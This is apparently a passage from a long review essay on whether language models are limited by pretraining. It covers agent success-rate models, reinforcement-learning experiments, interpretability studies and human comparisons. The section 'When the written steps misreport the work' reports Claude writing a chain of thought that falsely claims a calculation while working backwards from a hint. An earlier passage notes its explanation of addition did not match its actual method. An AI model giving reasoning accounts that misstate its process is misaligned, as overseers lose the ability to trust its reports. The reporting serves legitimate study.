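Puzzles have moves that researchers can count. For software work, the research organisation METR measures length by how long a person takes. An agent, in this setting, is a model that works on a task by itself using tools. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time. Its success rate on a task of length t is then

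S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the agent's half-life, the length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length squares the success rate, so an agent that completes 50% of one-hour tasks completes 25% of two-hour tasks.

The model also predicts that an agent can reach 80% success only on tasks about a third as long as those on which it reaches 50%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the measured lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which was close enough given the noise in the data. Ord suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them means failing the whole task, and that agents recover poorly from mistakes. A better agent can have a longer half-life, so a half-life isn't a ceiling.

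In February 2026, Ord changed his mind after seeing a new analysis of the same kind of data. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts a formula with an extra number k:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

If k is 1, the risk of failure stays constant. Below 1, it falls as the task goes on, and above 1, it rises. The estimates were about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people. For agents and people who all complete half of their one-hour tasks, these numbers imply very different results at other lengths:

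| Length of task | Constant risk (k = 1) | Agents (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 16 hours | 0.002% | 3% | 14% |

The slower decline for people might mean that they are better at correcting mistakes, but Ord had noted in 2025 that a mixture of easy and hard tasks, or of more and less skilled people, can produce the same pattern. Suppose half of the tasks have a half-life of 20 minutes and the other half three hours. Average success is then about 46% at one hour and 32% at two. If the overall risk were constant, success at two hours would be 46% squared, or about 21%. The risk therefore seems to fall, even though it is constant within every task, because the hard tasks account for fewer of the successes as length increases.

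Ruiqi Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the success curve alone can't separate these explanations, and tries to separate them by comparing repeated runs of the same task. If the risk of failure is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same kind. If the risk falls during a task, the single long run is more likely to succeed, because its second hour is safer. If the risk rises, the two short runs are more likely to both succeed.

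Zhao found no model in METR's data whose repeated runs showed a falling risk. In an older release, the runs suggested a rising risk for all five leading models. In a newer release, the result depended on where the human times came from, and it disappeared for tasks where METR had timed people directly. The method assumes, among other things, that separate runs are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. The data can't confirm either assumption. AI assistants did much of the mathematics, and Zhao reports checking it personally.

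Even if the estimates are right, they have two possible explanations. Agents may make mistakes more often as a task goes on, as Sinha and colleagues' non-reasoning models did, or tasks that take people longer may be disproportionately harder for agents. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to give agents the same task at several lengths.

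## Experiments on what reinforcement learning adds

Reasoning models beat other models on many of the ciphers, puzzles and long calculations, but those scores don't show where the improvement came from. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards may teach a model to solve problems that its base model could not, or it may only make the model more likely to find solutions that its base model could already produce occasionally. In the second case, pretraining would still set the limit for reasoning models.

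### How correct answers change a model

Most of the experiments use a version of this training called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) or a close variant. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, often eight, and each answer gets a reward of 1 if its final result is correct and 0 if it isn't. GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the answer's advantage, determines how strongly training raises the probability of that answer's tokens, or lowers it if the advantage is negative.

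If two of eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer then has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or 1.73.

| Correct answers out of eight | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success therefore has a large effect, but a group without any success has none, because every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that a model gets no training signal from the problems it most needs to learn from. If it solves a problem 1% of the time, about 92% of its groups of eight answers contain no correct one. The model could still get better at that problem by practising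 others that need the same method.

### Counting the problems within reach

To find out what a model could already do before this training, researchers give it many attempts. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

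A base model that is right 1% of the time solves the problem at least once in about 92% of batches of 256 samples (1 − 0.99^256), although in training with groups of eight samples, few groups would contain a correct answer.

In practice, researchers sample n answers, count the c correct ones and work out what share of all possible sets of k answers includes a correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

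Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. If one of four answers is correct, three of the six possible pairs include it, so pass@2 is 50%.

The ranking of two models can depend on k. Suppose model A has a 1% chance of solving each problem in a test on any given attempt, while model B always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the others. Model B scores higher at pass@1, by 60% to 1%, but model A scores higher at pass@256, by 92% to 60%.

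### Curves that cross

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models. Their mathematics experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and versions of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The six benchmarks ranged from the school problems of GSM8K to the 30 American competition problems of AIME 2024. They also tested models on programming and on mathematics with images, where the starting models had already received some further training. The paper was a runner-up for best paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

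The models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

To see how the gap develops during training, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 olympiad-level problems from a collection called Omni-MATH and tested it on 821 others:

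| Training updates | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The model's success rate on a single attempt nearly tripled over the whole run, with most of the gain coming early. The model also lost the ability to solve about 43 of the problems it could once solve in 256 attempts, mostly late in the run.

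Yue and colleagues also compared six training algorithms, and the results fit their conclusion less well. The trained models' pass@256 on the same test ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, compared with 69.1% for the base model. On MATH-500, all six trained models did slightly better than the base model at 256 attempts. This comparison uses GRPO scores from after 150 updates, so the loss relative to the base model may depend on how long training continues. Their claim that base models consistently do better when allowed many attempts is too strong for these results, but the trained models solved hardly any more problems than the base model within 256 attempts.

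The lists of solved problems are more direct evidence. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a stretch of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and its starting model solved 19 of those 20.

Yue and colleagues then asked whether the base model might have written the trained model's solutions. On two AIME problems, they found that the base model's perplexity was as low on those solutions as on its own more typical answers. They conclude that the reasoning paths were already in the base model. But perplexity averages over all the tokens, so a single unlikely step can have little effect on it. If one token in a 1,000-token solution has a probability of one in a million and nothing else changes, perplexity rises by only about 1.4%, yet the base model would almost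 never write that solution.

The researchers tested whether the trained model could no longer solve some problems because training makes its answers less varied. They raised its temperature until its output was as random as the base model's. This helped slightly, but the base model still solved more problems when both had many attempts.

In Go, reinforcement learning took DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero from random play to a level above every human player. Yue and colleagues suggest that language is different because there are too many possible texts for a model to explore from scratch. Pretraining makes exploration possible by directing the model towards sensible answers, but this also keeps it away from approaches that pretraining made improbable.

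Distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger one, did extend the range of problems a model could solve. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 solved clearly more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. Distillation is itself next-token prediction, so the small base model's limit came from what it had learned so far, not from the training objective, and training on better text raised it.

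### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A model with 256 attempts can also reach the right answer by chance. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) argues that when answers are numbers, pass@k increasingly measures chance as k grows. On AIME, for example, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 23% chance of hitting the right number in 256 attempts and a 64% chance in 1,024, the most that Yue and colleagues allowed.

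*Beyond Pass@k* proposes another measure, Cover@τ, which is the share of problems where at least a fraction τ of a model's answers are correct. With τ at 50%, model A in the earlier example scores zero and model B scores 60%. Cover@τ is a better guide to which model to use, but it is less helpful for deciding whether training adds abilities, because it gives a base model no credit for correct methods it rarely finds.

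Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and removed AIME problems that the model could sometimes guess without reasoning. The curves for the remaining 18 problems still looked similar. They also read the solutions to the hardest problems, those that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. The base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems on GSM8K and to five of six on AIME.

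These checks depend on what counts as sound. One of the two base-model solutions that Yue and colleagues print as correct is for a problem about 900 residents and four kinds of item. The problem gives how many residents own each item and how many own exactly two or exactly three of the items, and asks how many own all four. The model's method is right, but it adds the four ownership figures to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and later subtracts 805 instead of 905. The two mistakes cancel, so it gets the right answer, 73.

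Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to exclude such cases automatically in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. Their measure, CoT-Pass@k, counts a correct answer only if another language model approves the reasoning. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by reinforcement learning and reported that the base model often reached correct answers through flawed reasoning, while the trained model's reasoning was consistently rigorous. On this account, training improves the reasoning itself, but ordinary pass@k hides the improvement because it also counts the base model's lucky answers.

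CoT-Pass@k relies on a judge to assess the reasoning accurately. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) found that the original judge also approved most wrong answers. Judges mainly checked whether the reasoning agreed with the final answer, and they missed errors that the researchers had put into the steps. The average difference between CoT-Pass@k and ordinary pass@k was 19.7 points for an older generation of models and 4.1 for a newer one. The two measures do differ on the older Qwen2.5 base model, so these findings weaken the earlier result but do not overturn it.

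The curves also crossed in programming, where luck can't explain the result because a program that passes a full set of tests is almost never a guess. Lucky answers probably exaggerate how many mathematics problems base models can solve, but they aren't the only reason those models catch up.

### Similar gains without training

If reinforcement learning mainly makes good solutions more frequent, a better way of sampling from the base model should have a similar effect. Aayush Karan and Yilun Du tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025). Their method raises the probability of each whole answer to a power, such as 4, rescales the results to sum to one, and samples from the new distribution.

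This differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens one token at a time. Suppose a solution can begin in two ways. The first has a probability of 0.6 but leads to ten equally likely continuations, so each complete answer has a probability of 0.06. The second has a probability of 0.4 and only one continuation. At a temperature of 0.25, which raises each token's probability to the power 4, the model starts the first way about 84% of the time. If the same power is applied to whole answers instead, the single answer that starts the second way gets more than 99% of the probability. The method favours openings that lead to a high-probability answer, even if another opening is more probable.

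Nobody can list every possible answer, so the program approximates the new distribution. It starts with an ordinary answer, repeatedly rewrites it from a random point onwards, and keeps or rejects each new version based on the probability the model assigns it. This needs no checker or training, but it takes much more computation per answer.

Karan and Du report that base models sampled this way nearly matched GRPO-trained versions on MATH-500 and sometimes beat them on programming tasks. The GRPO versions were trained only on mathematics, which favours the sampling method in the programming comparison. The sampled answers also stayed varied, so results kept improving with more attempts. These findings strongly support the view that much of what such training adds was already in the base model. They are also evidence that the single answers people usually see from a next-token predictor understate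 what it has learned.

The changes inside the models give weaker support. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, interrupted training every ten steps and kept only the strongest single pattern in the change to each layer's weights. Rewards on the training problems fell well below those of ordinary training, but accuracy on new problems was nearly the same. The researchers read this as a sign that reinforcement learning mainly adjusts which answers a model samples. But a simple change to a network's weights can produce complicated new behaviour, so this result doesn't settle the question.

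### Longer training

In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA reached a different conclusion. They argue that longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning does expand the range of tasks a model can solve, including tasks that the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it had.

*Scaling Up RL* (2025), a separate NVIDIA report, describes how such training can continue without the model settling on a narrow set of answers. The researchers used about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, and about 16,000 hours of processor time. A small penalty kept the model close to a reference copy of itself. When progress stalled or scores fell, the researchers replaced the reference with a recent version of the model, which let the model move further from its starting point.

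With one attempt per problem (pass@1), scores rose by 14.7% in mathematics and by 54.8% on logic puzzles. The larger gain on puzzles suggests that training helps most where a model starts out weak, but pass@1 doesn't show whether the starting model would have solved the same puzzles in 256 attempts. The starting model was also a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters, already trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. So even if *ProRL*'s claim is right for that model, it is weaker evidence of what reinforcement learning adds to a model fresh from pretraining.

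### Problems that training loses

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, proposes an explanation for why the models in Yue and colleagues' study could solve a narrower range of problems after training. The problems at risk are those the base model solves about 0.2% to 10% of the time. Most groups of eight answers to such a problem contain no correct one. Training on other problems changes the same internal numbers and makes the model more likely to use the approaches it already uses most. The rare correct solution can therefore disappear before it appears in a group and earns a reward.

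One of Yue and colleagues' tests fits this account. They raised the group size from 8 to 32, which gives rare solutions more chances to appear. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly, but the base model still scored higher when k was large.

Zhou's remedy treats each problem according to how the base model does on it. An unchanged copy of the base model writes eight answers. If at least one is correct, ordinary training goes ahead. If none is, the training ignores rewards for that problem and only penalises the model for moving away from the base model's probabilities. Zhou tested this on Qwen2.5-7B and the Omni-MATH problems, and averaged three training runs:

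| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| GRPO with the remedy | 29.0% | 73.0% |

On a separate set of 3,000 problems, Zhou reports that ordinary training lost an average of 654 rarely solved problems and that the remedy reduced this to 91. However, the paper also reports 201 losses among all the problems, and this total can't be smaller than the losses among the rarely solved ones. The scores for the base model and the first ordinary run also match those of Yue and colleagues to the decimal, although Zhou describes a much longer run. The paper doesn't address either point, so its explanation is more convincing than its numbers, and the remedy needs an independent test.

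Zhou claims only that the remedy preserves existing solutions, not that it finds new ones. The remedy's higher pass@256 than the base model's is consistent with this, because making a rare solution more common also raises pass@256. If the chance of solving a problem in one attempt rises from 0.2% to 2%, the chance of solving it in 256 attempts rises from 40% to over 99%.

So the two answers to the original question differ in degree. A base model gives some probability to almost any text, and Yue and colleagues accept that even random tokens would eventually form a correct solution, given astronomically many attempts. If reinforcement learning raised a success rate from one in a million to one in ten, it would only have reweighted existing possibilities, but in practice nobody could have got that answer out of the base model. Pretraining sets a practical limit only if reinforcement learning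 can't amplify solutions that rare. It might do so in stages, with each round helping the model solve harder problems often enough to learn from them in the next.

### Problems newly solved

Cai and colleagues tried such a staged method on five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, they sampled 256 answers per training problem to find the problems the model rarely or never solved. A stronger model wrote solutions to between 20 and 43 of these, and the smaller model was trained on those solutions. They then trained it with ordinary GRPO on problems chosen for their difficulty.

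On average across AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500, pass@256 rose 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. In 538 cases, a base model had failed all 256 attempts at a test problem. The trained model solved 226 of these but failed 38 that the base model had solved, for a net gain of 188.

The count of 226 overstates the gain. A model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average has a 28% chance of failing all 256 attempts, and would probably solve it in a second batch. The base models would therefore have solved some of the newly solved problems if the researchers had sampled them again. The totals also appear to contain an error, since the published scores for one model imply 53 unsolved problems, not 86. The average gain of 9.8 points is better evidence because it doesn't depend on selecting problems that the base models failed.

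Some of the starting scores are oddly low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which is already a reasoning model, solved 15.2% of MATH-500 on the first attempt, while the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 49.8%. If the tests cut off long answers, for example, part of the improvement may have come from learning to finish within the limit.

The results don't show that reinforcement learning alone extends a model's reach. Cai and colleagues compare the base models, ordinary reinforcement learning and their complete staged method, so nobody can tell how much the teacher's solutions contributed. Yet ordinary reinforcement learning wasn't always confined to the base model's range, and its effect evidently depends on the starting model. It raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7%, more than the staged method did, but lowered Llama 3.1 8B's pass@256 on all three tests.

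Not every model kept improving from round to round. The number of training problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct couldn't solve in 256 attempts fell from 113 to 41 in the first round, then rose to 43 in the second and 45 in the third. For Qwen3-8B, the number fell in every round, from 88 to 71, 58 and then 48.

### From small models to large ones

These experiments used open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Yue and colleagues measured the growing loss over a run of 450 updates, each based on 128 problems with eight answers per problem, or about 460,000 answers in all. Frontier laboratories train much larger models for far longer on unpublished problems, and outsiders usually can't sample from the base models to make the same comparison. Yue and colleagues leave open whether more training would eventually let a model surpass its base model.

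A larger model might produce rare solutions often enough for training to reinforce them, or it might favor its usual solutions more strongly and explore even less. Its training may also include longer chains of thought, which let a transformer carry out more serial steps than a short answer does. Experiments on small models with modest token limits can't show which of these effects is larger.

Most of the test problems also have one short answer that a program can check. Yue and colleagues suggest that a model might find new approaches if it could act in an environment, see what happened and revise its attempt, which none of their trained models did. Developers can also train the next base model on the best solutions that the current one finds, so a limit that holds within one round of training need not hold across several generations of models.

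## Studies of the computation inside models

A model's answers rarely show how it reached them. For example, a network that has memorized sums can give the same total as one that adds. Researchers can get more direct evidence by reading a network's intermediate calculations and changing them to see how the output responds. These studies test the assumption that a system trained to predict text can only learn to imitate it.

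### How researchers read and alter a network

At each token, a transformer holds a long list of numbers called an activation vector, which every layer updates. Suppose a concept, such as "this square is empty", corresponds to a direction v in the space of these vectors. A linear probe checks for the concept in an activation vector h by multiplying each number in h by the matching number in v and adding the products. A high total means the concept is present. Researchers usually find v by fitting it to examples where they already know whether the concept is present.

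A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information. To test this, researchers replace h with h + a·v, where a sets the strength and sign of the change, and run the remaining layers as usual. If the network uses the concept, its output should change in a predictable way.

### A board that no token describes

*Emergent World Representations* (2022), by Li and colleagues, studies Othello-GPT, a transformer that learned to predict the next move in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. In Othello, each move flips the opponent's tiles that it traps in a line, changing their colour. The colours determine which moves are legal, but the lists contain only the squares played. Li and colleagues found evidence that the network keeps a representation of the current board and uses it to produce its moves.

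A follow-up by Nanda and colleagues, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), showed that the network represents each tile as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. Linear probes trained on this distinction can read the board. To change one of the player's tiles into an opponent's tile in the network's representation, the researchers subtracted the direction for "mine" and added the one for "yours". The network then predicted moves that fitted the altered board, although the list of moves in its input hadn't changed. Statistics about which moves tend to follow which would not explain this. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports similar board representations in seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5.

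But a network can track the board without using it to learn a new task. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave each board position a random label of 0 or 1, trained Othello models on a small number of labelled games, and examined how the models labelled other games. If the models generalise from the board, two games that reach the same position should get the same label, and games that reach different positions should often get different ones. The researchers scored each tendency separately, with 1 as a perfect score. Their pretrained transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62. The same design without pretraining on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84, so pretraining had not improved either score.

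The pretrained models tended to treat different positions alike when the same next moves were legal in both. Mamba models trained to write out the whole board often got tiles wrong but still produced a board with exactly the same legal moves as the true one. Next-token training puts some pressure on a network to track every tile, since a tile that is irrelevant now may matter later, but less pressure to make the full board the easiest basis for a new task.

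### Orbits without gravity

Vafa and colleagues also asked whether a network that predicts orbits would learn Newton's law of gravitation. They simulated 10 million sequences of planetary positions and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict what came next. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position in solar systems that were not in its training data.

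The researchers then trained the network further to predict the force on each planet, which under Newton's law is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. They searched for a formula that matched the network's predictions and found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When they ran the search on a comparison model that was given the masses, positions and velocities directly, they found the correct law every time.

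Part of the test may have been unfair. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but that mass has almost no effect on its path, because a heavier planet is also harder to accelerate. The orbits therefore contained very little information about the planet's mass, which the comparison model was given directly. This doesn't explain why the formulas left out distance. The simplest explanation is that the network could predict the orbits without the force. Johannes Kepler predicted orbits accurately from ellipses decades before Newton, and a network can lower its loss in the same way.

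In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace the failure partly to how positions were turned into tokens. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each with its own token. These tokens start with unrelated vectors, so the network has to learn from data that interval 3,500 lies next to interval 3,501. In the trained model, the best linear probe recovered only about 86% of the variation in position from these vectors. Without accurate positions, a network can't calculate accurate distances or forces.

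Liu and colleagues gave their transformers continuous coordinates instead of tokens, and added noise during training so that small errors would do less damage. With a long context, the networks fitted an ellipse to all the earlier positions, as Kepler did. With a very short context, they developed an internal representation of the force. The reason lies in the equation of motion. Over a short interval Δt,

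next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

Two positions are too few to determine an ellipse by geometry alone, but the network can calculate the next position from them if it can compute the acceleration.

Both groups trained their networks to predict the next position, so this objective doesn't rule out learning Newton's law. However, Liu and colleagues knew which law they were looking for and chose changes that favoured it. They also abandoned tokens, which a language model can't do. Adding data might not have fixed the original design. In simpler tests with 7,000 intervals, the benefit of more data diminished, while cutting the number of intervals to 128 greatly improved the network's map of space.

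### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

The Othello and orbit models are small networks, each with one narrow task. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in 2024 by their employer, Anthropic. They trained a second network to reproduce part of Haiku's computation using 30 million features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept such as Texas. For a given prompt, they mapped which features influenced which others. Because the second network only approximates Haiku, they checked their maps by changing the corresponding activity in Haiku itself.

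In one experiment, the researchers prompted Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, Claude answered Sacramento. A direct link from Dallas to Austin was also active, so both two-step inference and a memorised association contributed to the original answer.

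The result for poetry was more surprising, because Claude prepared possible rhymes in advance. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. If it had improvised, the search for a rhyme would have begun near the end of that line. The "rabbit" features also helped to select the word "like", which sets up the comparison.

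To test whether this was a plan, the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, and Claude wrote a line ending in "habit". They then took 25 random poems and inserted either "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word. Claude ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. After a first line about moonlight, for example, inserting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green." In the carrot poem, the researchers tried a similar change at each token, and only the change at the line break had an effect.

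A model that writes one token at a time can still choose a later word first and write towards it. That word is only a short way ahead, and the star-graph experiments suggest that models can't plan far ahead without writing out their steps. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the features they used missed some planned words or because Claude doesn't always plan. Claude had received further training after pretraining, so the result doesn't show which stage of training produced the ability to plan.

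### Adding 36 and 59

When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, it uses two paths at once. The first estimates the sum, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 leading to a feature for a sum near 92. The second uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, and a feature that works like an entry in a memorised table gives a sum ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

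When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method taught in school. But when they traced the answer in that conversation, they found the same two paths. According to Lindsey and colleagues, the mismatch arose because the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while the adjustments made during training shaped how it adds.

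This is direct evidence that Claude adds by a different method from the one people report, but it doesn't simply recall whole sums. The same table entry, for 6 and 9, was active when Claude predicted the end time in an astronomical record and the year in a journal citation. In the citation, the volume number ended in 6 and the year before the journal's founding ended in 9, so the publication year had to end in 5. Replacing this entry with the one for 9 and 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. Claude had therefore learned a piece of arithmetic that it could apply in text without a written sum.

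Unlike the school method, this method works only if the rough estimate is within five of the true sum. Otherwise, combining it with the last digit gives the wrong answer. Getting that close is easy with two-digit numbers, but with ten-digit numbers the "rough" path would have to get nearly every digit right. A model limited to these two paths should fail on long sums unless it writes out the work column by column.

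### When the written steps misreport the work

A chain of thought can misreport a calculation too. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude a problem that required multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, with a hint that someone had worked out the answer as 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as if it had calculated it, but the trace showed it working backwards from the hint by dividing 4 by 5. The true value is about 0.755, with the angle in radians. When the researchers changed the hint, Claude's written steps changed to reach the new answer. On an easier problem, it correctly gave the square root of 64 as 8 whatever the hint. These examples make a plausible chain of thought weak evidence, by itself, of how a model found its answer. They don't show how often this happens, because they were selected and come from a model that isn't a reasoning model.

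### A shared workspace

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers published a broader study, mainly of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for concepts that a model is ready to put into words, even if it never does. For each layer ℓ, they calculated

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

Here h_ℓ is the activation at that layer and h_final is the activation at the last layer, at the same token or a later one. The derivative measures how a small change in h_ℓ affects h_final. The researchers averaged it over 1,000 prompts to separate a general readiness to produce a word from the details of any one text. Combining J_ℓ with the model's final step, which turns activations into token scores, gives a direction for each token in the vocabulary. At a typical position in the middle layers, about 25 of these directions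 were meaningfully active, and they accounted for less than 10% of the variation in the activations.

This small part of the activity carried many of the intermediate results. When Sonnet 4.5 had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" was active although it appeared in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing it with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a similar unstated step, such replacements produced the intended new answer 70% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 worked through (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 in order within a single forward pass, with 21, then 42, then 49 becoming active in successively later layers.

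The same concept could also feed many different tasks. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage while the researchers replaced the workspace direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French":

| Task | Usual result | After the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
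| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether a French sentence interrupts it | Yes | Yes |

The last two tasks didn't depend on the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues infer that the model needs the workspace to report a fact or use it in a new way, but not for routine processing. When they deleted the ten most active directions at each position over a wide range of layers, accuracy barely fell on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions, but dropped nearly to zero on questions with a hidden step. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. The researchers think that written steps take over some of the workspace's functions, which would give reasoning models an advantage beyond the extra forward passes.

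They also found the workspace in a base model, and they conclude that next-token prediction is enough to produce it. The finding matters more for the ceiling argument than any single example of reasoning, because it rules out the possibility that later training created the workspace from nothing.

The name comes from a theory of human consciousness, in which information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues claim that the model's workspace has several of the same functions, such as supporting reports and deliberate reasoning. They take no position on whether models have experiences and don't claim that a transformer copies the brain's architecture. Unlike in the brain, activity within a forward pass can't loop back to earlier layers. Their method detects only concepts with a single-token name, produces some readings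 that nobody can interpret, and doesn't let them predict which new tasks will need the workspace.

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) contains responses from outside experts invited by Anthropic. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped to develop global workspace theory, call the finding a landmark but point out that people can hold only three or four items in working memory, and that the brain sustains its workspace through feedback loops. They add that many of the 25 active directions may describe the same few ideas. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on an open model, so the evidence doesn't come only from Anthropic's own systems.

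### From traced cases to a ceiling

Othello-GPT, a next-token predictor, represents a board that its text leaves unstated, and researchers can alter that representation. Next-token predictors can also do more than react to the words so far, since changing a planned rhyme changes the line that leads up to it. The assumption that prediction can teach only imitation therefore fails for these models and tasks.

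None of these studies measures the best performance these models could reach, and they cover a biased sample. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. The calculations they couldn't trace may be cruder or more sophisticated than the ones they could. Nobody has yet traced a reasoning model's computation in this way through the whole of a long, difficult solution.

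The failures are just as hard to generalise from. In the orbit experiments, the network used ellipses or forces depending on how much of the past it was given as input. To show that a shortcut such as the ellipses reflects a ceiling, researchers would have to find that it persists when the data, the input format and the later training change, and these studies rarely vary more than one or two of those.

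## Comparisons with human reasoning and learning

The argument for a ceiling also depends on the premise that people reason differently from language models. Claude 3.5 Haiku's two-path method of adding 36 and 59 is one clear difference, but a single sum is little evidence about reasoning in general. Researchers test the premise more widely by giving people and models the same problems and comparing their mistakes as well as their scores.

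### Believable conclusions and expected words

In logic, whether a conclusion follows doesn't depend on whether it is true. "All birds can fly, and penguins are birds, so penguins can fly" is a valid argument with a false conclusion. "All flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers" is invalid, although roses are flowers. People often misjudge such arguments because of whether they believe the conclusion, a tendency psychologists call a content effect.

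*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen et al., 2022) compared models with human participants on three kinds of problem. Models and people both handled simple inferences from one sentence to another fairly reliably, and content made only a modest difference. On arguments like the two above, the believability of the conclusion biased both models and people.

The remaining problem was the Wason selection task. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The solver must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule. The answer is A and 7, since only a vowel paired with an odd number would break it, but most people don't choose the 7. People do much better when the rule is that beer drinkers must be over 18 and they have to decide whom to check. Models also did better when the rule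 was realistic.

Later studies found the effect in other reasoning tasks. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) describes work by Bertolazzi and colleagues in which models choosing between several conclusions preferred the plausible ones, whether or not they followed from the premises. Balappanawar and colleagues found content effects across various other rules of inference.

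People can reason despite a bias toward plausible answers, so the same bias doesn't prove that a system can't reason. But people and models may make the same mistake for different reasons. Models learn from text written by people with this bias, so they could have picked up the errors by imitation. People can also learn to set their beliefs aside, as logic students do.

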